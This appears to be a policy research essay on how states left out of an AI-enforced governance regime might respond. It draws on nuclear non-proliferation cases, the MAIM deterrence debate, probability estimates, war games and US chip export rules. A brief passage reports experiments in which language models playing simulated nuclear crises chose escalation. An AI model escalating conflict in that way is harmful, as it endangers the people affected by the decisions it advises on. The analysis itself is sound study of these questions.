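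Civilian nuclear help has lasted better, partly because it also helps the enforcers. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Their programmes attract monitoring that can reveal weapons work, and make them more vulnerable to sanctions. But recipients can misuse the help. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

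MIRI's offer of access to supervised computing clusters might work in much the same way. A country whose hospitals and companies relied on those clusters would be easier to watch and punish. It would also be less able to divert the technology than India was, provided the supervisors kept the chips. Governments would see the dependence as well as the benefit, and those with a choice might prefer to have less computing power but control it themselves.

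India later succeeded by holding out. It never signed the NPT, tested more bombs in 1998, and endured sanctions for a few years. In 2008 the United States and the other main suppliers agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology anyway, because Washington wanted a partner in Asia. An Indian government outside an AI regime could reasonably expect to succeed the same way, by waiting until the regime's members wanted its help more than its compliance.

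#### Libya

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya had been under American and UN sanctions for years when it began secret talks with the United States and Britain in 2003. In December it agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and within weeks American aircraft had flown centrifuge parts and weapon designs to Tennessee. According to CNAS, Gaddafi was promised sanctions relief and informal security assurances. The sanctions ended and Western oil companies returned. In 2011 Gaddafi's forces threatened to crush an uprising in Benghazi, and NATO began an air campaign to protect civilians. The campaign helped the rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and they killed him in October.

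Most of Libya's nuclear equipment was still in crates in 2003, so Libya might well have had no bomb by 2011 even if Gaddafi had kept the equipment. NATO also intervened because of the uprising, which the 2003 disarmament deal did not cover. Neither point would reassure another ruler, who would want protection against dangers that nobody had mentioned when he disarmed. Forethought's commitment not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of states in good standing has the same gap, and would not have protected Gaddafi from the rebels and conventional air strikes that overthrew him.

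#### Ukraine

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory, but the launch codes were in Moscow. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined the NPT and sent the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantling missiles.

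Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine militarily. They responded with sanctions, weapons and intelligence but sent no troops to fight. Russia could also veto any action by the UN Security Council.

It is uncertain whether Ukraine could have kept a working deterrent. It would have needed to take control of the warheads, maintain them without Russian help, and withstand pressure from Moscow and Washington. John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should try, because Russia might attack.

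Ukraine received the fuel and money it was promised, which it could use at once. The promises about the future depended on a future government in Moscow. In case B, a state that disarmed would depend on the restraint of two governments, either of which could begin a protective action without the other. Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum suggests that having several guarantors helps little if one is the likely attacker and none of the others has promised to fight.

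#### The lessons other governments drew

Some governments have said what they learned from military attacks. North Korea announced after the invasion of Iraq that accepting inspections had led to war instead of preventing it, and in 2011 it described Libya's disarmament as a trick that had left the country open to attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi that spring for packing up his nuclear equipment and giving it to the West. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reports that a lawmaker questioned whether the treaty still matters after the attacks on Iran's own plants.

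Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the policy. North Korea had already tested a bomb when Libya's government fell, so it was using Libya to justify a decision it had already made. Khamenei's government accepted limits on its programme in 2015, four years after he mocked Gaddafi, but it insisted on keeping its enrichment plants, which Libya had given up. Iran seems to have learned from Libya to bargain without surrendering anything it could not rebuild. Despite what happened to Ukraine, no government that was complying with the NPT in 2014 has since announced that it is building a bomb.

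An excluded state that learned from these cases might therefore still sign an agreement with an AI regime, but it would resist giving up chips, factories or researchers that it could not replace, which are exactly what the regime would want. Miller suggests letting Congress vote on such deals early, providing sanctions relief promptly, and settling the weapons issue without waiting for every other dispute to end. These remedies would help a little. A contributor to a discussion of Miller's work on ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, was more pessimistic, arguing that the Iran deal showed how tempting it is for presidents to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

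### The states that leave no trace

Iraq, North Korea and Iran dominate discussions of enforcement because they defied it. Governments that considered a bomb and quietly dropped the idea leave few records and get little attention. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Sweden worked on a bomb and stopped in the 1960s. South Africa built six and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads under assurances like Ukraine's, and Russia has not invaded either.

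A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that 50 governments consider building a nuclear bomb, and 40 of them depend on the United States. The threat of sanctions deters 36 of the 40. The other four begin and stop when sanctions are imposed, while the ten independent governments begin and carry on despite sanctions. Counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed would give four successes out of 14, or 29 per cent, although the policy would have changed the decisions of 40 of the 50 governments.

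The same reasoning can also make enforcement look more effective than it was. If 30 of the 36 never really wanted a bomb, the policy changed the decisions of only ten of the remaining 20. Many countries had other reasons for restraint, such as cost, public opinion or an American promise to defend them. Miller's comparison of periods before and after the threat became credible helps to separate these explanations, but the Cold War was also ending during his later period, which reduced some countries' need for a bomb.

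The table compares seven cases, including three in which the state gave way.

| State | What the enforcers did | What the state did next | What it had left to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1970s | The United States threatened loans and the alliance | Cancelled a plutonium plant | American military protection |
| Taiwan, 1970s–1988 | The United States pressed it twice to stop | Resumed in secret, then gave up | American arms and trade |
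| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Began a covert weapons programme | Little, as long as nobody found the programme |
| Libya, 2003 | The United States and the UN kept sanctions in place for years | Gave up its programme | The prospect of oil investment and normal relations |
| North Korea, 2002–2006 | The United States ended a deal and fuel deliveries | Left the treaty and tested a bomb | Trade with China, which continued |
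| Syria, 2007 | Israel destroyed a reactor | Cleared the site, with no known successor | A war with Israel that it would have lost |
| Iran, 2018–2026 | The United States restored sanctions, then attacked with Israel | Enriched more, then shut inspectors out of bombed sites | Safety from further strikes, and its value as a treaty member |

Threats worked on the dependent states but mostly failed on the isolated ones. Libya fits only partly, since it was isolated but wanted to end its isolation. These are seven selected cases, so they illustrate Miller's finding but add little evidence for it. They suggest that most outsiders would comply with an AI regime, as MIRI hopes, many of them before anyone noticed they had been tempted not to. They also suggest that the regime would have most trouble with a few governments that had already lost the benefits it could withhold.

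### What would be different for AI

#### Visible infrastructure

Enrichment plants and reactors are large, unusual buildings, and weapons-grade material has no ordinary use. Even so, the IAEA does not know where Iran's newest enrichment plant is. A data centre that trains the most powerful models uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, so satellites and power records might reveal it. But it looks much like a data centre that streams films or processes payments, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. A cluster at MIRI's threshold of 16 advanced chips would fit in an ordinary room.

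The regime would therefore depend more on inspections inside ordinary businesses and less on spotting forbidden buildings. It would also be more likely to hit civilians' computers by mistake. Fuhrmann found that several of the nuclear facilities that states attacked were peaceful or under IAEA safeguards, although peaceful nuclear plants are much easier to tell from weapons plants than permitted data centres are from forbidden ones.

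#### Concentrated chip supply

The regime's greatest advantage over the nuclear enforcers is that it has fewer suppliers to control. Many countries have uranium, and a Pakistani engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. According to MIRI, American companies design most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, and three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the special memory the chips need.

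This gives the members of a broad coalition something close to the leverage that Washington had over South Korea, but over nearly every country at once. Threats worked in Miller's study because of this kind of dependence. But the dependence would last only as long as supply stayed concentrated, and sanctions would encourage outsiders to develop their own supply. In case A, China would have the motive and the money to do so, and could then supply others, as Khan did.

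#### Speed

Sanctions worked slowly on Libya, which was under them for more than a decade. A regime that expected a dangerous AI model within a year or two could not wait that long, and might resort to sabotage much sooner than states trying to stop nuclear programmes resorted to bombing.

A delay would also be less useful against an AI programme than against a nuclear one. If better algorithms continued to cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, a state that lost a cluster and took two years to replace it would need only a ninth as many chips to train the same model in the same time. A state enriching uranium would see no comparable reduction, because the work needed to turn natural uranium into weapons-grade material stays the same. The regime could offset the effect of better algorithms by improving its own defences, but under MIRI's freeze it could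 not do so by training stronger models. It would probably have to strike repeatedly or keep outsiders from doing algorithmic research at all.

#### Software that can be copied

Iran's missing uranium is a fixed quantity. Inspectors know that 440.9 kilograms existed, that Iran needs a certain amount for each bomb, and that each kilogram can be in only one place. But a trained AI model is a file that a state can copy to a few hidden drives, and destroying the data centre that trained it would not remove those copies. The regime could still prevent large-scale use by controlling the chips needed to run the model, unless the model ran well on ordinary computers.

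Copying also makes it much harder for a state to prove that it has disarmed. Libya could put its centrifuge parts on an aeroplane, and South Africa could let inspectors compare its records with the uranium it had left, but no government could show that it had deleted every copy of a model. The regime's members might then keep sanctions in place because they still suspected a hidden copy, as the United States did with Iraq in the 1990s over hidden weapons. An outsider that expected this would have little reason to give up its models. The regime could avoid this by demanding only that states surrender their chips, which inspectors can count, or accept supervision of them, and by relaxing sanctions once a state had complied, though it would have to accept that some of those states still had copies of their models.

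## Analyses and war games of AI rivalry

Most of the governments that bombed or sanctioned nuclear programmes were much stronger than their targets, but analysts of AI rivalry usually start with the United States and China, which could each damage the other's projects. They disagree about whether the threat of sabotage would restrain both countries or lead them into war. An AI-enforced regime would rely on the same threat, so the debate is relevant to how a strong excluded state would react.

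### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival reach superintelligence alone, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. They conclude that other states would try to disable the project before it succeeded, and that a government expecting this would have little reason to start. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

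Rivals could begin by spying on a project, then secretly degrade its work, attack its computers openly, and bomb its data centres if that failed. As a last resort, they might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. The largest training runs need thousands of chips, and building a data centre for them underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one.

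The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this and compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very encouraging, since inspectors can no longer find some of Iran's enriched uranium.

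Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to arise without a treaty, but they want governments to make it more stable. They say each side should tell the other how it would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and leave them unfortified. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect its secrets. They intend the standoff to last until states can agree on something better, not for decades.

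Case A resembles a strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues reject, in which one project seeks a monopoly on advanced AI. They expect China to attack such a project rather than wait for orders from Washington. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and states would break a treaty that was not backed by force. MIRI's draft for case B addresses the lack of enforcement by providing for force. But under MAIM every great power's project remains vulnerable to sabotage, while members of an AI-enforced regime would want to protect their own projects and keep outsiders' projects vulnerable.

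### Delaney's estimates

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three claims about an American attempt to build superintelligence alone. Delaney gives each claim a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
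| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States succeeds | 70% | AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into dominance | China's nuclear weapons might still protect it |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by stealing models |
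| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than dominate China | Washington might think that China was bluffing |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 per cent. Delaney justifies multiplying them by calling the claims largely independent, but independence is not required when each estimate already assumes the earlier claims. It is hard, however, to make the estimates properly conditional. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong American response. It would therefore attack mostly when it had reason to think that the United States would give way.

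Suppose, for example, that the US government is equally likely to be cautious or stubborn. A cautious government would back down 90 per cent of the time and a stubborn one 30 per cent, for an average of 60. Suppose also that China can partly tell which it faces, and attacks the cautious government 80 per cent of the time and the stubborn one 40 per cent, again averaging 60. The United States would then back down after 70 per cent of the attacks rather than 60, and the overall figure would rise from 25 to 29 per cent.

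The definitions matter more than this adjustment. Delaney counts China as attacking only if it delays American projects by at least six months, so the estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of such a delay whatever the United States does next, and a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That 17 per cent includes both war and cases where an American project carries on in better-protected sites.

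The 25 per cent also leaves out the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues most want, in which the United States foresees the attack and never races. Delaney recognises that an American government might make this choice, but the second estimate counts only attacks that take place. The total is therefore closer to the chance that sabotage works than to the chance that deterrence works. It is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, falling to 15 per cent if each is ten points lower and rising to 39 per cent if each is ten points higher.

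These are one researcher's judgements, and the first may be too high for now. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. Delaney expects their awareness to grow as AI improves.

### From two rivals to a regime and its outsiders

The same three steps can describe an excluded state that fears the regime, attacks it and makes it back down. The values in the table below are illustrative, except for Delaney's in the first row.

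| Situation | Outsider expects to lose its power | Outsider attacks and causes serious delay | Regime backs down | All three | Attack without backing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney: China against the United States | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Case A: China | 80% | 60% | 60% | 29% | 19% |
| Case B: France or India | 20% | 10% | 30% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Case C: a small holdout | 30% | 2% | 10% | Under 0.1% | 0.5% |

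In case A, the founders would announce that they intended to build superintelligence, so China would have less reason to doubt the danger. They could also back down more easily than a lone American project, because they could offer China better membership terms without abandoning their work. But the United States and its allies might find it humiliating to rewrite their charter under attack. These considerations roughly cancel out, so the table uses Delaney's figure for backing down unchanged.

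Russia would add to the danger. Delaney thinks it might have more reason than China to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If Russia had a 20 per cent chance of attacking, independently of China, the chance that at least one of them attacked would rise from 48 to 58 per cent. The founders might reduce this risk by offering Russia rewards for staying neutral, as Schweller's account of bandwagoning suggests.

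In Case B, outsiders have much less to gain from sabotage. The members have stopped training stronger models, so an attack on their data centres would not delay any breakthrough. An attack could still disable the regime's surveillance for a while and help hide a covert programme, but France or India would probably rather hide a project than attack. The more dangerous standoff would be between the members, since the United States and China would each worry that the other was training in secret.

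A small holdout in case C could hardly damage the regime's computers at all. Its best chance would be to avoid notice.

Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff of this kind requires security at the leading projects to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. A case A project would aim for stronger security than that, so China's ability to interfere would be greatest at the beginning. In the models of preventive war, this would strengthen the motive for an early attack. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises the planners of an American-led project to prepare for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens attacks, including nuclear strikes, once it believes the project is close to a decisive advantage.

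### Red lines and visibility

A threat of sabotage works best when both sides know what would trigger it. Delaney points out that a country could enlarge its data centres and training runs little by little, without taking any step that clearly justified an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design the next generation without human direction. They add that vague threats can also deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and rivals seem reluctant to test that limit.

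David Abecassis of MIRI objected that automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months or years. It may also be hard to tell when AI research has become automated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that the coding agents already used in AI engineering may be an early stage of that automation. A rival that waited for complete automation might act too late, but if the first sign of automation were enough to justify an attack, rivals would already have a pretext.

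An enforcing regime could publish a numerical limit, such as MIRI's cap on training runs, which would be much clearer than a private understanding between rivals but might measure the wrong thing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress because better algorithms can substitute for them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model developed for much less than American companies usually spent.

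Arnold describes two mistakes that poor visibility could cause. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and sabotage it. Or it might miss a new method and do nothing until China had won. Each side would also know the other might attack on a mistaken suspicion, which would give both a reason to attack first.

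An excluded state would see even less of the members' AI work than a rival would see under MAIM. The regime could inspect the excluded state, but its members would probably not let that state inspect them in return. In case B the members could correct this by opening some of their own sites, since they would have stopped training and would have fewer secrets to protect. The founders in case A would be reluctant to open theirs, because an inspector might learn how to copy or sabotage the project.

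*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also warns that secret sabotage could lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation, because a state might not know that an adversary had already compromised its systems. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker, because the risk of sabotage is enough to deter. But a state that mistakes sabotage for an engineering failure learns nothing about what its rivals will tolerate. A regime that wanted outsiders to understand the limits it sets would have to admit at least some of its operations, as MIRI's draft requires.

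### A hair-trigger balance

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that threatening to destroy a rival's AI programme would deter anyone. They point out, as Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, that a state that stops its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well continue and hope to escape destruction. They also fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia.

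Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Pressure that increases in stages would force the rival to spend money on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it carried on, everyone else would have clearer evidence of its intentions. They also think that critics are blaming MAIM for tensions that any race to superintelligence would cause. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would reduce that danger.

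Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, which advises the US government, thinks the threat is also impractical because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that the Cold War was stable because neither side could disarm the other by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a permanent policy.

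He would have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep investing, and make their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly aims to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. These ideas assume that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps. If it arrived suddenly, a resilient industry might not help the losing side much.

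An enforcing regime could not adopt this solution in full. It could protect its members' systems and promise not to attack licensed projects, but it has to be able to disable prohibited ones. An outsider that dispersed and protected its data centres for defensive reasons would look as if it were preparing to cheat.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of AI development in two papers collected by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when governments misjudge one another's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger because companies and countries skip precautions to stay ahead. If Kreps is right, the freeze in case B could prolong that uncertainty for decades unless inspections were good.

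Brundage also distinguishes a coalition's enforcement from a rival's pre-emptive strike. The coalition would threaten force against anyone who broke defined safety standards, while the rival would strike partly because no such standards existed. The distinction helps the regime justify its actions to its members and perhaps to neutral governments. But an excluded state that never accepted the standards would still see foreign countries attacking its computers.

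### Nuclear-armed outsiders

Delaney's first claim depends heavily on whether superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon extends his doubts about a disarming first strike, discussed earlier with the models of preventive war, to missile defence. He argues that even if AI produced a perfect shield against missiles, a threatened state could try to smuggle small nuclear devices into the other country beforehand. He concludes that a country without AGI would remain dangerous to invade and could resist coercion over its most important interests. In his view, neither an intensive arms race nor a pre-emptive attack is worth the danger.

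If Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon, Delaney's 70 per cent would be too high and China would have less reason to attack a case A project. But Fearon's argument is about territory and survival, and nuclear weapons would do little to protect China's AI industry from a remote shutdown. So China might feel safe from conquest but still retaliate against the regime's data centres.

In the same collection, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent attacks on AI projects into three groups: making the attacks fail, punishing the attacker, and rewarding restraint. Punishment is difficult when the attacker can remain anonymous, and an excluded state could exploit this. The founders would then have to either do nothing or punish the most likely suspect. If they punished an innocent outsider, they could give it a reason to join the guilty one.

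### A race that defeats itself

People who favour an American race to build superintelligence assume that the technology would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if both assumptions hold, rivals would have good reason to attack the project. Katzke and Futerman add that American leaders might lose control of a technology they believe could defeat a superpower. If they kept control, the few people who ran it would have enough power to overwhelm democratic government at home.

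They name three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war: its rivals do not understand the stakes, the project stays secret, or the rivals think they could win the race. A case A regime would meet none of them, because its charter would announce its aim and its restrictions on training and trade would reduce China's hope of winning. The founders would also face a dilemma, because the project invites attack if superintelligence is decisive and cannot protect its members as they expect if it is not.

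Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 1, and restraint while the other side races at 0. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because it could lead to war or loss of control. If the state believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*). The state therefore holds back when *q* is above one half, and reliable inspections could give it that much confidence.

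In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, say 5. Racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so trust alone would not be enough to secure restraint. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth for both, but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. In another RAND model, the choice to accelerate depends on how the expected benefits of arriving first compare with risks such as uncontrolled AI.

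These models show what follows from assumed payoffs, which nobody has measured. A regime could change those payoffs. If its members would disable any prohibited project, racing alone becomes less attractive, and restraint can become the better choice even in what was a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint must also be worth something to an excluded state, and a share of the gains would help with that more than another threat would.

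Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, disagree because civilian and military AI often do the same things, so thorough inspection would reveal economic and military secrets. Current practice supports their view, since the Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also sell to the public. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware. Outsiders would accept this more easily than a ban, but it would do little to stop a civilian laboratory from building superintelligence.

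### Reassuring outsiders

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival that has superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that this ignores what a leading state could do to earn trust. Their paper, *Demonstrating Restraint*, surveys several practical measures.

Some of these measures would apply to the AI systems themselves. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how its models should behave. Delaney adds that the models could refuse to help overthrow a foreign government and block attempts to build a successor without the same safeguard. Other measures would change the rules on starting a war or limit which officials could use the systems. An outsider would still need to check that the members had not kept another model without the safeguards.

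Patell and Guest explain that gestures requiring little sacrifice are unconvincing because a government that planned to exploit its advantage could make them too, then break its word once it was strong enough. A believable signal has to require a sacrifice that an aggressive government would not make. A record of keeping promises helps, but the attacks on Iran and the fall of Gaddafi have damaged America's.

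A regime's leaders might not reassure China by leaving the technology in private hands. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work, including AlphaGo, its program for playing the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. Promises from a company would therefore mean little without promises from its government.

Patell and Guest note that adversaries may expect an American advantage to be temporary, in which case restraint has to last only until they catch up. A regime would have to reassure outsiders for longer. Case A would forbid them from catching up, so its assurances would have to last as long as its restrictions. Case B would also restrict outsiders for decades, but they would need protection only from the members' existing systems, not from ever stronger ones.

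### War games

In war games, people make decisions in the role of governments. RAND runs the largest published series through its Infinite Potential platform. According to Girven, policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders played 52 two-hour sessions, each using one of nine scenarios about an AGI crisis. Sessions averaged about 13 players, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. They were meant to prepare officials for such crises, not to predict what officials would do.

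The table describes several exercises that concern AI rivalry or an AI crisis.

| Exercise | Players | Scenario | What players did or had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, a session in Paris | 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers | The United States and China race to AGI in 2026 | The American team blocked all chip exports to China |
| Two Moonshots, RAND | Participants advising the US government | China runs a state AGI programme while an American company asks for help | They often backed investment and looser energy rules |
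| Robot Insurgency, RAND | Four groups acting as senior members of the National Security Council | An AI crisis whose source is uncertain | They had to recommend an American response |
| Red Kraken, CSIS, July 2026 | Members of two committees of the House of Representatives | China runs an AI-assisted cyber campaign | They had to consider the American response |

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that the chip embargo in the Paris game led the moderator to raise the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Such an invasion would be an excluded power's response outside AI, as Stalin's was in Berlin. But because the moderator decided the odds, the game shows what its designers thought plausible and isn't independent evidence that an embargo would provoke an invasion.

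Players in the Two Moonshots exercise had to judge whether China's timetable and the American company's claims were credible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on that scenario found that players who believed whoever came first would gain a large advantage wanted a more aggressive response. This fits Delaney's argument that expecting dominance increases the willingness to act, although players who already favoured confrontation may also have been more inclined to believe in the advantage.

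*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the four Robot Insurgency sessions. The scenario made it hard to tell who was behind the crisis, which the full RAND report treats as a central problem for the players. A regime would face the same problem if someone sabotaged its data centres. *Red Kraken*, an exercise by the Washington think tank CSIS, involved serving politicians, who would have some influence over a real response. They and the RAND groups all played the American side, so neither exercise could show what an excluded state would do.

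No published war game appears to have tested an enforcing regime against the states it excludes. A few tabletop exercises have included an international agreement to pause AI, with the United States leading it or China pressing for it, but apparently without teams outside the agreement having to choose whether to submit, hide or attack. These exercises therefore cannot show how often outsiders would sabotage the regime, ally against it or yield. A useful test would need separate teams for the regime, China, Russia and a few smaller countries, and many sessions in which the organisers changed only one condition, such as whether the members had frozen their own training.

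Even that test would have limits, because players who order a strike face no real casualties or elections afterwards, and a two-hour session cannot reproduce years of mistrust. Participants who volunteer for an AGI exercise may also take superintelligence more seriously than most ministers do.

Researchers have recently replaced the human players with language models. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie 2026) discusses experiments that placed these models in simulated nuclear crises and produced headlines about bloodthirsty machines. Language models can play thousands of rounds cheaply, which would solve the problem of small samples. Governments may come to rely on AI advisers, and the models' choices are evidence of how those advisers might behave, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese or Indian leaders would choose.

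### Support for a preventive attack

Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 as part of its war with the United States, not to stop an AI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) records a proposal for attacks that would have that purpose. Critics widely called the proposal reckless.

A small survey experiment, *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, asked participants to imagine that their national security advisers had unanimously recommended an immediate military strike against an AI threat to the country's survival. Of those who read the scenario, 38 per cent authorised the strike. That is a large minority for such a drastic act, but a clear majority did not authorise it despite the unanimous advice.

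Readers of the scenario also thought cooperation somewhat more likely. They put the chance that the United States and China would allow mutual inspections of AI laboratories within a century at 28 per cent, compared with 23 per cent in the control group, and the chance of a robust mutual pause at 19 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. The combined result was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and a similar experiment with 40 Americans found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. At most, the fear of war might make an agreement seem more realistic.

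The method of attack may strongly affect public support. In survey experiments on military strikes in general, Americans preferred cyberattacks to conventional weapons, and the expected number of civilian deaths influenced their views more than anything else. A regime that disabled computers without killing anyone would probably face less opposition at home than one that bombed buildings.

Delaney claims that Washington would back down, and assumes that the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 37 per cent rated American leadership in AI as critical, the highest possible rating. Delaney's assumption may still be true, since the survey did not ask people to choose between leadership and war.

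These surveys mostly cover Americans, who would be inside the regime in cases A and B. They give some idea of how willingly members would enforce the rules, but much less idea of whether people in China, Russia or India would support resistance, or whether their governments would listen to them.

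## How governments respond to AI controls today

American surveys cannot show how excluded governments would behave, but several governments already face AI controls they had no part in making. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in December 2025 it began building a coalition around the chip supply chain. Although the coalition does not disable anyone's AI projects, it is the nearest existing equivalent to case A. At least seven of the nine founders Forethought proposed had joined it by June 2026.

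### The American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, has changed course several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide system of tiered chip licensing. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* let officials consider license applications for some chips bound for China case by case instead of normally refusing them.

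In November the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more computing than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That limit is nearly fifty times the size of cluster that MIRI would monitor. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

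The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Bureau thinks chips may be reaching China through them. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt. The five governments are subject to restrictions they had no say in, so they are excluded states in a mild sense. Washington has also tightened its rules twice and loosened them twice in under two years, which gives these governments little reason to rely on any promise of access.

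### The coalition around the supply chain

The coalition is called Pax Silica. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of it, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that it is based on the idea that American security is inseparable from America's technological edge. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

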